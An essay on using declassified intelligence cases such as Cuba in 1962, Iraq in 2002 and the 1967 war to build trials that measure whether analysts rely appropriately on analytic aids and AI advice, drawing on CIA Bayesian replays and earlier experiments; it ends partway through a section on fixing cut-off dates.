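# Declassified intelligence cases as tests of reliance on analytic aids

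## How a past case can test reliance on an analytic aid

Intelligence analysts judge things that other governments try to hide, such as where an army is going, whether a state is building a weapon, or what a leader intends. Their aids range from step-by-step methods for testing an assumption to AI systems that process reports and propose an answer. An aid is worth having only if the analyst follows its good advice and rejects its bad advice. Checking whether analysts do this requires knowing which advice was good, but most intelligence questions never get an answer clear enough to tell.

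Past cases can avoid the problem because governments have declassified many of the papers behind some well-known assessments, and the outcomes are now public. A researcher can collect the papers that analysts had on a given day, called the cut-off date, and give this case file to participants along with advice from an aid. The researcher can then compare the participants' judgments with what turned out to be true. The case file may not include anything later than the cut-off date.

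Intelligence agencies rarely measure whether the analytic aids they use help. For *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed US managers and analysts about set procedures such as listing rival hypotheses and looking for evidence against each. Use of these techniques had grown since the intelligence failure over Iraqi weapons, but none of the agencies routinely measured their effect on the quality of analysis.

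### What an estimate is, and why so few have an answer

An intelligence estimate is a formal assessment of something its writers do not know for certain. The best-known kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The US National Intelligence Council, which is responsible for NIEs, describes them as the intelligence agencies' most authoritative written judgments on national security issues. A Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) is an NIE prepared on short notice, usually on a narrower question.

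Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, count judgments about the present and the past as estimates, as well as forecasts. They give the example of a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate in which US agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme. This was an estimate because the American analysts did not know whether Iran had done so, although someone in Tehran did.

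Abbot Smith, who worked for years in the office that drafted the NIEs, reported in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) that he had tried to go back over old estimates and count the correct judgments, but that this "proved to be impossible". One obstacle, though not the main one, was the number of judgments. Smith reckoned that nearly two decades of NIEs contained at least 25,000, most of them too easy to earn anyone credit.

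Many judgments concern facts that never come out. Analysts may write that a foreign politician is in serious trouble, but if nothing much follows, they may never learn whether he was. Other judgments are conditional, such as a forecast of what Moscow will do if Washington takes a particular step. If Washington never takes that step, the forecast is neither right nor wrong.

Many more cases make poor tests because their judgments were vaguely worded. Smith took "probable" to mean a chance of about 60 or 65 per cent, so if a "probable" event fails to happen, that does not show that the analysts were mistaken. "Possible" is even harder to test, because almost anything is possible. British officials had similar trouble in 1951, when the Joint Intelligence Committee, which wrote the government's main assessments, reviewed 36 of its papers on communist intentions. *How do we know if an intelligence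 analytic product is good* (Riehle, 2025) reports that 25 were "proved correct", three were incorrect, and eight were "not yet proved incorrect". The reviewers admitted that they had sometimes drafted equivocally enough to leave themselves a wide margin. Later reviews still had this problem. In a Canadian study that Riehle cites, only 80 per cent of forecasts were clear enough to score, and US graders who reviewed Office of Naval Intelligence products found 45 per cent of the judgments unclear.

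When analysts warn of an attack and the government's mobilization deters the enemy, the warning looks like a false alarm. Riehle tells of General Martin Herem, who on taking command of Estonia's defence forces in 2018 reportedly told his intelligence chief that failure was written into the chief's job description, because people would blame him if he raised the alarm and no war came, or if he kept quiet and war came.

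In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, has evaluators score a sample of products each year from 0 to 3 on matters such as sourcing, logic and the handling of uncertainty. The evaluators normally skip the standard on accurate judgments because they have no dependable way to apply it. A high score therefore can't replace checking a product's judgments against known answers.

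Friedman and Zeckhauser do not accept that the task is hopeless. They argue that the main objections are conceptual rather than technical, and that agencies could score their estimates without major changes to how they write them. They may well be right about the agencies' output as a whole, but a test of reliance needs only a modest number of questions with firm answers. Artner and colleagues describe the ideal question as a factual one on which the agencies lacked definitive knowledge when they wrote but later obtained reliable information. Writers on intelligence call this a puzzle. A mystery depends on a decision or event still to come, but it can also be used once the event has happened or plainly has not.

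### Reliance, and when it is appropriate

Reliance is how far a person's final judgment follows an aid's advice. It is behaviour that researchers can observe, whereas trust is an attitude that they commonly measure by asking people about it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Another person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

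A person relies on an aid appropriately when they follow its advice where that advice is right and keep their own judgment where the advice is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

A researcher can measure how much participants rely on an aid without knowing the correct answers, by counting how often they end up agreeing with it or how often they change their answer after seeing its advice. Of the 22 experiments, eight reported the first count and eight reported the second. Suppose an analyst changes her answer to match the aid in nine cases out of ten and keeps her own, different answer in the tenth. If the aid was right in the nine and wrong in the tenth, she relied on it appropriately every time, but if the reverse was true, she got all ten wrong. Both counts are the same either way, so the researcher needs the correct answers to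 tell whether her reliance was appropriate.

Uncritical reliance is easy to miss when the aid is very accurate. A participant who accepts all the advice from an aid that is right 95 times in 100 will score 95 per cent without examining any of it. The analyst was supposed to contribute in the other five cases, so a trial has to include some wrong advice, and the researcher has to know which advice is wrong.

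### The trial in four steps

The basic trial runs in this order:

1. The participant reads the case file and the question. One scorable question is an item, and a case usually yields several.
2. The participant gives a first judgment, without help.
3. The participant sees the aid's advice on the same item.
4. The participant gives a final judgment, keeping the first one or changing it, and the researcher compares it with the answer key.

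Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this order in some form. Four (some of them part of larger sets of studies) showed the advice from the start. That is arguably closer to how people use many aids, but the researcher can't see whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

Researchers can simulate the AI's advice instead of using a working system, as they did in about seven of the 22 experiments. Scripted advice, which the experimenter writes in advance and presents as the output of an aid, is useful for past cases because the experimenter can choose which items get wrong advice. However, Raees and Papangelis caution that people may behave differently with a simulated system than with a real one. They also note that 20 of the experiments used novices, so the results may not apply to professional analysts.

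Cuba in 1962 shows how an item works. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, recalled that work on a Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) began when reports from the island indicated that Soviet deliveries of military supplies were accelerating steeply. The estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), is dated 19 September. With that date as the cut-off, an item could read, "Will the Soviet Union have medium-range ballistic missiles in Cuba within a month?"

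The *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, an intelligence paper of 19 October 1962 now in the historical records of the State Department's Office of the Historian, places at least one Soviet missile regiment at two launch sites near San Cristobal, with eight missiles at each. If the test question is whether there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, the paper supports the answer "yes". That answer is the outcome key, meaning the record of what turned out to be true.

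Some participants get the correct advice on this item, which is to answer yes and expect the missiles. The reasons in the script can draw only on what people could have known by the cut-off date. One is that such missiles would bring the Soviet Union considerable military advantage, as the September estimate acknowledged. Another is that the anti-aircraft missiles then arriving might soon shield later developments from American detection. That worry appears in a CIA cable of the day before, which the State Department's historians list as *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* (John McCone was the CIA's director). If a participant first answered no, switching to yes counts as appropriate reliance on the aid, and staying with no counts as under-reliance.

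Other participants are wrongly advised not to expect such a deployment. The experimenter hardly has to invent the reasoning for this advice, because the estimate called the deployment "incompatible with Soviet practice to date", and the cable adds that it would risk US intervention. This is decent reasoning from capable people, so it makes a fairer test than an obvious blunder would. A participant who first answered yes has relied appropriately if they keep that answer and over-relied if they change it to no.

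| First judgment | Advice | Final judgment | Result (the key is yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes (right) | Yes | Appropriate reliance |
| No | Yes (right) | No | Under-reliance |
| Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Appropriate reliance |
| Yes | No (wrong) | No | Over-reliance |

The table leaves out participants whose first judgment already matched the advice. If a participant thinks the answer is no, reads wrong advice that is also no, and then answers no, the plain definition counts this as over-reliance, even though she may have ignored the advice. Raees and Papangelis report that a newer family of measures excludes such trials for this reason. Researchers can exclude them only if they recorded the first judgment. If participants answer with a percentage instead of yes or no, researchers can also measure degrees of reliance. For example, a participant who moves from 20 to 50 per cent after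 advice of 80 per cent has moved halfway towards the advice.

### Three cases and three difficulties

Three historical cases supply the worked examples.

In September 1962, US agencies thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to put medium-range missiles in Cuba. Photographs taken on 14 October showed what appeared to be such missiles in the early stages of deployment, according to a CIA memorandum that Alpha History reproduces as *Probable Soviet MRBM sites in Cuba*.

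Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, starting the Yom Kippur War. Until the eve of the attack, Israeli military intelligence had held that the two countries were unlikely to go to war. Riehle lists the war among the cases researchers have used to explain how intelligence fails.

In October 2002, US agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

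These cases are famous, so participants may recognize them. Someone who works out that the island is Cuba can reject the wrong advice from memory, and her result will look like excellent judgment. Removing the names may not prevent this, because the events are so distinctive. The same worry applies to a language model used as adviser or participant, since its training text very probably included accounts of all three cases.

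Knowing how events ended can also create hindsight bias, the tendency to see the ending as more predictable than it was. Smith wrote that events are seldom inevitable, "even though hindsight often makes it look that way". The researcher is as exposed to this bias as the participant, because the researcher knows the answer while choosing papers for the file and writing the advice.

Finally, competent people may dispute the verdict. No one doubts that the missiles were in Cuba, but readers have disagreed even about what the September estimate meant. The McCone telegram describes it as a judgment that a deployment was "unlikely". Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that the intelligence board had concluded "without reservation" that the Soviet Union would not make Cuba a strategic base. Smith replied that the drafters had nowhere stated even that the Soviets would "probably"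 not do it, though he conceded that the text left exactly that impression. The October photographs do not settle whether the judgment was reasonable on the evidence available on 19 September. Answering that requires an evidence key, which gives the judgment that the case file best supports, whatever happened later. If competent inquiries or historians still disagree about the answer, the item is contested, and a participant who departs from the key has not clearly made a mistake.

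## What earlier experiments with real cases did

Researchers tested analytic methods on real events decades before analysts had AI advisers. In the late 1960s the CIA replayed past crises to see whether a mathematical rule would have helped, and later researchers gave participants files on a rocket failure and on an explosion aboard a battleship. None of these studies was designed to measure reliance on advice that might be right or wrong. But they show how to turn a real event into an experimental task, and a reliance trial would face several of the same difficulties.

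### The CIA's replays of Cuba and Korea

In the summer of 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence built a mathematical model of how an analyst revises a forecast during a crisis, and tried it on crises that were already over. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, explains how it worked. He was a CIA analyst who took part in the research. The model used Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability from the eighteenth century that gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

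revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Zlotnick's example has two boxes of poker chips, one with 60 per cent red chips and the other with 40 per cent. A gambler has one of the boxes in front of him but doesn't know which, so his starting odds are 1 to 1. He draws a red chip. The probability of that is 0.6 with the first box and 0.4 with the second, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 3/2. Multiplying the starting odds by 3/2 gives revised odds of 3 to 2 that he has the mostly red box, and these become the prior odds for the next draw.

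People tend to revise their odds less than Bayes' rule implies. In experiments at the University of Michigan, volunteers read a scenario and judged how much more likely each event would be if war were coming. When those judgments implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, the volunteers' own estimate was typically 2 to 1. The rule could therefore serve as an aid by showing analysts what their own judgments of each item imply.

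The CIA's first completed replay covered Cuba in 1962. The team weighed two hypotheses, that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to the island and that it would send only other military aid. The team set the odds at 10 to 1 against missiles as of January 1962. By then more than 200 reports from agents and refugees had alleged missiles in Cuba, but aerial photography had not confirmed any of them, and Moscow had never sent strategic missiles to another country. The team then worked through the evidence from January onwards, giving each item a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating. By mid-September the odds had come down to 3 to 1 against missiles, and by the end of the first week of October they were even.

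In one item, a Cuban (Che Guevara, in one account) reportedly described NATO's bases as a belt around the Soviet Union and added that "in September Cuba is going to be the buckle in this belt". The team judged this 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not, but gave the reports a reliability of only 0.5. In the simpler of two corrections that Zlotnick describes, the reliability rating becomes an exponent, so 1.5 falls to its square root, about 1.22. Starting from odds of 10 to 1 against missiles, this item alone would bring them to about 8 to 1 against. The team judged signs of friction between Havana and Moscow 1.2 times as likely if missiles were not coming, with a reliability of 0.8. With the same correction, adding these signs takes the odds back to about 9.4 to 1 against.

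The replay stopped at two dates and gave a different answer at each. A test builder can likewise date one item mid-September and another early October. Both would have the same outcome key, since the missiles did come, but on these figures the evidence key would be "probably not" for the first and "about even" for the second.

The starting odds matter a great deal, however. The evidence up to mid-September multiplied the odds by a little over three, and by early October the total had multiplied them by ten. If the team had begun at 3 to 1 against instead of 10 to 1, the same evidence would have brought the odds to slightly better than even in September and to more than 3 to 1 in favour of missiles in October. Zlotnick recognised that although collection on Cuba had been massive, the reports covered comparatively few subjects, so there were too few separate items to outweigh the starting odds.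 He suggested that analysts might do best to report how far the evidence had shifted the odds, and he recommended running the calculation several times with different figures. Anyone who uses the rule to write an evidence key should do the same, and should treat an item as contested if reasonable starting odds lead to opposite answers.

Zlotnick's team counted each event, rather than each report of it, as one piece of evidence. Otherwise a minor event that many people had reported would outweigh a more telling one that few had noticed. Successive photographs of work on one anti-aircraft site, for example, could count as a single item. A builder who wants to know how strongly the case file supports an answer needs a similar rule, since ten documents may all repeat one observation.

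Refugee reports of missiles caused another problem. To rate their reliability, the analyst would have to decide whether there were missiles in Cuba, which was the question he was trying to answer. The team avoided this by judging only how much more likely such an unconfirmed report would be if missiles were on their way, without judging whether it was true.

The blog post *Bayes Theorem at the CIA* (2020) describes another replay, from a declassified 1968 CIA report called *Bayes' Theorem in the Korean War*. According to the post, the CIA wanted to know whether the theorem could have predicted China's entry into the war in 1950. An imaginary analyst started on 15 September with three hypotheses, giving a probability of 0.1 to China sending more than 100,000 troops to fight, 0.3 to a smaller intervention, and 0.6 to no intervention with its own combat troops. By mid-November, updating had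 raised the probability of the large intervention to 0.75.

The starting figures came from the wording of intelligence reports of the time, which the CIA turned into numbers using a fixed scale. "Probably" counted as 0.7 and "almost certainly not" as 0.1. Smith put "probable" slightly lower, so other scales were also reasonable. A test builder who converts an old estimate into a percentage also has to choose a scale, and should do so before looking at the outcome.

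The rule's probability of 0.75 in mid-November, up from 0.1, may not have been much of a warning, because the news site LAist dates China's intervention to October. By that dating, the replay ran on for weeks after the event had begun, and part of the evidence behind the 0.75 may have been news of Chinese troops already in Korea. The rise may therefore be less of a success than it looks next to the CIA's estimate of 12 October, which reported "no convincing indications" that China intended full-scale intervention. An item for a reliance trial would need a cut-off date before the troops crossed, or a question that only later events could settle, such as whether their number would pass 100,000.

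Outsiders can't check which evidence most affected the result, because censors blacked out most of the discussion of it in the released report. A CIA study of the agency's reporting on the intervention lists the relevant estimates and the agency's daily and weekly summaries from those months. Someone who could obtain these documents would have a better basis for a case file than the 1968 replay provides.

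### Past crises or current ones

The people who assigned the ratios in 1967 knew that missiles had been in Cuba. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, accepted that such knowledge was a risk in any replay. His procedure was to assemble the evidence available before the outcome, read the old estimates to learn how analysts had interpreted it, and choose ratios that "honestly reflect" those interpretations. But no one seems to have checked whether the ratios did. The mid-September odds agreed with the estimate published at the time, which is somewhat reassuring. The evidence may have warranted the sharp rise afterwards, or the people assigning the ratios may have produced it because they knew that a discovery was a week away.

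Testing a method on current events removes hindsight, because nobody knows the answer yet. Zlotnick thought this approach had a "disabling disadvantage" for studying warning. Dramatic events are rare, so a trial that starts today will usually end with the status quo intact. Researchers can't identify in advance the few questions that will end in surprise, because an outcome they could predict wouldn't be a surprise.

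The CIA's later trials support his point. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* compares the Bayesian method with conventional analysis on the question, in August 1969, of whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's nuclear facilities within a month. No attack came. In late 1973 the agency began a trial on whether North Vietnam would launch a major attack on the South, and a parallel trial with analysts from other agencies followed in February 1974. Weekly reports went out until 13 June. No offensive came, and the CIA (1974) concluded in its critique of the project that there was no way of knowing whether the method would have given early warning.

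The Vietnam trial produced something close to an observation of reliance. Early on, several analysts complained that the formula was pushing their estimates lower than they were comfortable with. Their own judgments lagged behind the calculated figure by a week or two, and then most of them came to accept much lower odds of an attack. The CIA counted this as evidence that the method helps analysts change their position when the evidence calls for it. That may be right, but the critique describes no comparison group working without the formula, and analysts might have lowered their estimates anyway as weeks passed without an attack. Because the formula pointed towards what happened, the trial also could not show whether analysts would have resisted it if it had been wrong.

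Replays let the researcher choose cases in which something did happen, but if every case is a famous surprise, a participant could score well by always predicting the worst. Zlotnick wanted a method that could warn of sudden change without constant false alarms, and he argued that a few interesting examples could not show whether one method was better on average. A reliance trial needs several cases for the same reason, including some in which the alarming answer was wrong.

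He also described how evidence that looks decisive afterwards can look weak at the time. For example, a large country that has been threatening a small neighbour may move troops towards the border. With hindsight, this looks like a strong sign of invasion. But if an analyst at the time already believes that the large country is applying every pressure short of invasion, the troop movements are almost as likely under "no invasion" as under "invasion". The likelihood ratio is about 1 to 1, so the evidence barely changes the odds of invasion. Someone writing an evidence key should therefore ask what else the evidence could have meant to a careful reader on the cut-off date.

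Zlotnick's account of President Kennedy's warnings shows how a simple aid might go wrong. In 1962, Kennedy publicly warned that the United States would take a grave view of missiles in Cuba. An analyst reasoning mechanically would raise the odds of missiles, because a president is more likely to issue such warnings if missiles are coming. But Kennedy presumably hoped the warnings would deter Moscow, which would lower the odds. An experimenter who needs wrong advice that sounds reasonable could base it on this kind of confusion.

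### Ten analysts and the Ariane 501 failure

The CIA's replays had no participants in the usual sense. *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001) is a better model for a study with participants. The researchers watched ten professional intelligence analysts, with 7 to 30 years of experience, work on the loss of Ariane 5, a European rocket. It exploded about 30 seconds after lift-off on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, carrying four scientific satellites called Cluster. Its software included code from the slower Ariane 4, and the rocket's horizontal velocity grew too large for that code to handle.

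In a session of three to four hours, each analyst used a searchable database of about 2,000 reports, mostly from the press and trade journals, to prepare and give a short spoken briefing on when and why the accident happened and what its immediate effects were. The analysts thought aloud as they worked, while two researchers recorded their searches and the reports they opened. About 60 per cent of the reports dealt with the accident, about 35 per cent gave background such as other launch failures, and the rest were irrelevant, including some about women named Ariane. The researchers had marked nine reports as especially informative.

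The results exclude two of the ten participants. One refused to finish without a printer, because he spotted discrepancies by laying printed reports side by side. The other analysed the loss of a different satellite. The written question had not named the rocket and referred only to a satellite that the European Space Agency lost in 1996 on the first launch of a new design. Disguising a case with such vague wording can leave participants answering a different question.

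Of the remaining eight, four relied mainly on reports from the especially informative nine and made no inaccurate statements in their briefings. The other four relied on weaker reports, and three of them made a total of six inaccurate statements. The more accurate group spent an average of 78 minutes on the analysis and read 22 reports, while the other group averaged 32 minutes and 7 reports. Patterson and colleagues think persistence is the best explanation. But there were only eight people, and the researchers sorted them into groups afterwards, so the result doesn't prove that more reading caused the better briefings.

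The inaccurate statements had three sources:

- **Assumptions that usually hold.** One analyst said that insurance would cover the loss of the satellites. Payloads often have insurance, but these had none.
- **Errors in the reports.** Two analysts read the same two conflicting accounts of why the rocket had swivelled. One noticed the conflict and chose the later, more authoritative account. The other apparently didn't notice and repeated the wrong one.
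- **Information that had gone out of date.** An article of 5 June 1996 quoted a scientist who said that the Cluster programme would end. One analyst repeated this, having opened none of the later reports that the programme would rebuild its satellites.

All three mistakes would be good models for scripted wrong advice, because professionals made them unprompted. The analyst who rejected the wrong account of the swivelling said it "sounds good".

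The database ran from 1994 to 1999 and included reports of the official inquiry's findings, so analysts could learn why the rocket failed from articles such as "Board faults Ariane 5 software". They mostly compared explanations that other people had already worked out. This surprised Patterson and colleagues, who saw little sign of analysts gathering data and working out for themselves which hypotheses best explained it. Writing an estimate is a different task, because no document available to the analyst contains the answer.

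A reliance trial could use the same material with an earlier cut-off date, but the answer key would have to change too, so the builder has to settle the date before deciding which advice is bad. If the file stopped a week after the explosion, the statement that the Cluster programme was finished would have decent support, and a participant who accepted it from an aid would be following the evidence, even though the programme later recovered. With the full database, a participant who accepted the same statement would have failed to look for updates.

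Their records of what each analyst opened would also be valuable in a reliance trial. All the participants missed some of the nine best reports without realizing it. An analyst who rejects good advice after reading the document that supports it has weighed the evidence and disagreed, but if she never opened the document, the problem may be her search. Both cases count as under-reliance, though an agency would need a different remedy for each.

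The researchers considered whether some analysts had known more about the accident beforehand. *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 1999), the longer report of the study, notes that most participants had some related expertise but that none could have answered the question adequately without searching. The 2001 paper reports little evidence that knowledge of the accident explained the difference between the groups. Someone building a test from a case as famous as Cuba could not expect prior knowledge to have so little effect.

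### The USS Iowa explosion

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, directly tested an aid that was a procedure rather than an adviser. They worked at MITRE, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and at George Mason University. The procedure, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws up a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, fills in how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, and pays particular attention to evidence against each hypothesis.

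The case was an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. Participants considered three hypotheses: a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard or too far into the gun, friction had produced a spark, or another crewman had planted a device. The 24 volunteers all worked for a large research and development company, and 12 had worked as intelligence analysts. Half of the 24 learned and used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and half did not. Everyone read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds of 15 and divided 100 points among the hypotheses after each round.

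The researchers chose this case partly because no one has established conclusively what caused the explosion. Published material supported each of the three possible causes, so they could select evidence that pointed one way at first and another way later. The evidence in the first two rounds favoured the ramming and sabotage hypotheses and included nothing against any of the three. Evidence against them came in the last two rounds, and by the end friction had the best support on the researchers' own ratings.

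Ramming, rather than friction, had the highest average score in both groups at the end. ACH users gave ramming an average of 36 points and friction 32, while the others gave ramming 43 and friction 29. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

The clearer result was that participants gave more weight to evidence for the hypothesis they already preferred, though they rarely read an item as pointing in the opposite direction from the researchers' rating (14 times out of a possible 984). Cheikes and colleagues measured this extra weight as the correlation between a participant's confidence after one round and her ratings of the evidence in the next. A correlation near zero means that earlier beliefs had little influence on the ratings.

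| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| With experience as intelligence analysts | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Without such experience | 0.19 | 0.77 |

ACH seems to have helped the novices a great deal and the experienced analysts not at all. (The difference in the top row is not statistically significant.) A trial on novices alone would have made ACH look much better than it was for its intended users. This is a strong reason to recruit professionals for a test if professionals are going to use the aid.

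The groups were small, with only five to seven people behind each figure, and they rated the items at different times. ACH users rated each item as they read it, whereas the others rated all 60 after giving their final verdict. The researchers found no sign that the delay had affected the ratings, but they checked only the experienced analysts. The large difference was among the novices, and timing might still explain some of it. In a reliance trial, participants with and without the aid should give their judgments at the same points.

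An advantage of using an unsettled case is that nobody can remember the right answer. In a questionnaire at the end, participants reported how much they had already known about the explosion, and the experienced and inexperienced groups did not differ. But a case without an answer can't provide an outcome key, so the researchers made an evidence key. They rated the items independently and removed any that bore on more than one hypothesis or whose direction they disagreed about. The resulting file was tidier than most real ones, yet the participants still disagreed with the ratings. Cheikes and colleagues concede that people who stayed with their first hypothesis may have been responding properly to the evidence as they saw it.

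This uncertainty did limited harm in a study of bias, because the researchers could compare each person's ratings with that person's earlier beliefs. It would do more harm in a reliance trial. If an aid had recommended the friction explanation and a participant had stayed with ramming, only the ratings of four researchers would have supported calling that under-reliance.

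## Choosing cases and rebuilding the file as it stood

The best-known intelligence cases don't make a fair test of reliance by themselves, because the official view was wrong in nearly all of them.

### What makes a case usable

Both the judgment and the event it concerns should have dates. In March 1950 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought war with the Soviet Union unlikely before 1952 but set no end to the period it was judging. Riehle notes that the assessment could therefore have applied to the rest of the Cold War. The test builder can repair such a judgment by writing a deadline into the item. CIA officers who reviewed old NIEs in the 1950s usually waited 6 to 12 months before marking a forecast, which is a reasonable default for the deadline.

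Enough of the evidence behind the judgment must also be public. Participants who read only the finished estimate can agree or disagree with it, but they can't weigh the underlying reports for themselves.

The outcome should be something a stranger could check. The CIA reviewers sorted judgments into "on target", "off the mark" and "cannot tell", and a builder should drop anything in the last group. A case is still usable if people disagree about how well the analysts did. *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures* (Kern, Gustafson and Hansen, 2026) describes such a disagreement over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Robert Gates, later the CIA's director, held that the agency had seen the crisis coming well in advance. Douglas MacEachin, another senior CIA officer, called it an intelligence failure because the size of the invasion surprised policymakers.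 Analysts had expected the Soviets to step in gradually, but they sent more than 30,000 troops. An item asking whether at least 20,000 troops would enter by the end of the year has a firm answer regardless of who was right.

Less famous cases are better because participants may remember how a famous one ended. If the event is famous, a less familiar question about it may still work.

### Why famous cases are mostly failures

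The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in *Roundtable 10-15* that almost no studies of intelligence failure compare failures with successes. Official reviews are also unbalanced, because governments tend to hold a post-mortem, a review of how an assessment was made, after a policy has gone wrong. Jervis (2022) adds in *Why postmortems fail* that political pressure and psychological bias usually lead these reviews to use flawed methods.

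Successes are also harder to document because, as Kern and colleagues note, agencies tend to keep them classified for longer. Among mistakes, the harmful ones get most of the publicity. Jack Davis, a long-serving CIA analyst whose essay Bruce (2016) introduces in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*, pointed out that the public hears little when analysts fail to foresee good news. His examples include the collapse of the East German regime.

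A test made up only of intelligence failures rewards participants for always rejecting the official view, which takes no judgment. Suppose the test has 20 yes-or-no items, and the aid gives right advice on ten and wrong advice on ten. The official view was wrong every time, so right advice always contradicts it and wrong advice always repeats it. A participant who always rejects the official view will therefore follow all the right advice, reject all the wrong advice and score 100 per cent.

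If ten of the 20 items come from successes and the aid is right on half of each group, the same participant still gets all ten failures right. But on the successes she rejects the right advice five times and follows the wrong advice five times, so her overall score falls to 50 per cent, which is what she could expect from guessing.

Her habit would give the right answer on Cuba, Israel and Iraq. Always predicting the worst would give the wrong answer on Iraq, where the official view was the alarming one. A good set of cases therefore needs to be balanced both in whether the official view was right and in whether it was alarming.

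| | Official view was right | Official view was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming** | Yugoslavia, 1990: the country will break up | Iraq, 2002: it has chemical and biological weapons |
| **Reassuring** | Middle East, 1967: Soviet forces will not intervene | Cuba, 1962: Soviet missiles are unlikely |

If each of the four cells holds the same number of cases, a participant scores 50 per cent by always accepting the official view, always rejecting it, always expecting the worst or always expecting calm.

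One way to find successes is to start from a list of old estimates instead of a list of famous events. The builder could draw estimates at random, much as the US evaluators draw products for their yearly scoring, and then look up the outcomes. Many of the judgments would be too easy to be worth testing, as Smith found, so the builder should keep only those where a sensible person at the time might have expected the opposite.

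### Companions for the famous failures

The CIA's analysis before the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 is a well-documented success. *Getting it Right* (Robarge, 2005) follows it almost day by day. Egypt had just closed the Gulf of Aqaba, Israel's only access to the Red Sea. On 23 May President Johnson asked Richard Helms, the CIA's director, for an assessment. Four hours later Helms had a paper concluding that Israel could defend itself against simultaneous Arab attacks on all fronts, or hold three fronts while mounting a major offensive on the fourth.

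Two days later Israel sent Washington an estimate by the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, claiming that Israeli forces were badly outgunned. The CIA's Office of National Estimates, which drafted the NIEs, replied within five hours that the claim was probably a gambit to win American supplies and support. On 26 May, in a longer paper, the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated that Israeli armour could breach Egypt's forward lines in Sinai within "several" days. War began on 5 June and ended with an Israeli victory and a ceasefire on 10 June.

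The DIA now claims that the paper correctly predicted the days the war would begin and end. Robarge, who was the CIA's chief historian, corrects the claim about the end. Drafts had estimated that the Israelis would need seven to nine days to reach the Suez Canal, but the agencies dropped that figure while agreeing on the text. The builder should therefore take the wording from the original paper, then replace its "several days" with a number. An item could ask, "If war breaks out, will Israel breach Egypt's forward lines in Sinai within a week?"

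The same episode includes a non-event, something people had reason to fear but that did not happen. On 26 May the Office of National Estimates also concluded that the Soviet Union would not send its own forces to save the Arabs from defeat. It sent none, although on 10 June the Soviet premier threatened "necessary actions", including military ones, if Israel did not halt its advance. Kern and colleagues argue that a non-event is a fair test of intelligence only if people could realistically have imagined the event, and the premier's threat suggests they could.

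The Office of National Estimates doubted that Moscow had encouraged Egypt's provocations, but *Too Little, Too Late* (2011) sets out the claim that the war resulted from a deliberate Soviet plan to provoke an Israeli attack and justify a massive intervention. So a test item on whether Soviet forces intervened has a firm answer, but the answer to one on what Moscow wanted is contested.

Successes may also involve easier questions than failures. Robarge attributes the success of 1967 partly to one clear question, hard military data and a crisis that lasted only about three weeks. In Cuba the agencies had to guess at a secret decision by a few men in Moscow. If every success in a test is about military strength and every failure is about intentions, participants can learn to trust or doubt the official view according to the type of question. The Soviet item from 1967 is a better match for Cuba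 because both concern how much risk Moscow would take. American analysts expected caution in both cases, correctly in 1967 and wrongly in 1962.

The alarming estimate that proved right is *Yugoslavia Transformed*, an NIE of October 1990. According to Riehle, it forecast that the federal system would be gone within a year and that the country would dissolve. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the following June. The question for a test item could be whether any republic would formally declare independence within a year, since a declaration is easier to date than the end of a federal system. The file will probably be hard to rebuild, because fewer papers from 1990 are public than from the 1960s or 1970s.

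The Iraq case is a false alarm, and so, in a sense, is the Mossad estimate of 1967. If the Americans were right about that estimate, Mossad itself may not have believed it. It would still work well as scripted wrong advice, because a real intelligence service gave it to a real government.

A builder could also draw non-events from quiet years in countries that later had a crisis. Kern and colleagues did this with Iran and Afghanistan, treating 1973 to the mid-1970s as a period of relative success to compare with the run-up to the upheavals of 1979. Diplomats reported student protests in Iran in 1973 and labour unrest in 1976, but the Shah, Iran's ruler, stayed in power. The builder can set the cut-off date in 1976 and ask participants whether the Shah will fall within a year. The cables are written in much the same style as those of 1978, so participants can't use style to tell which year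 ended in revolution.

### Fixing the date and building the register

The builder first sets the cut-off date, and on a busy day the hour and time zone too. The cut-off must fall comfortably before the outcome. For Afghanistan, Kern and colleagues used 24 December 1979, the day of the invasion, which would be too late for a forecasting item.

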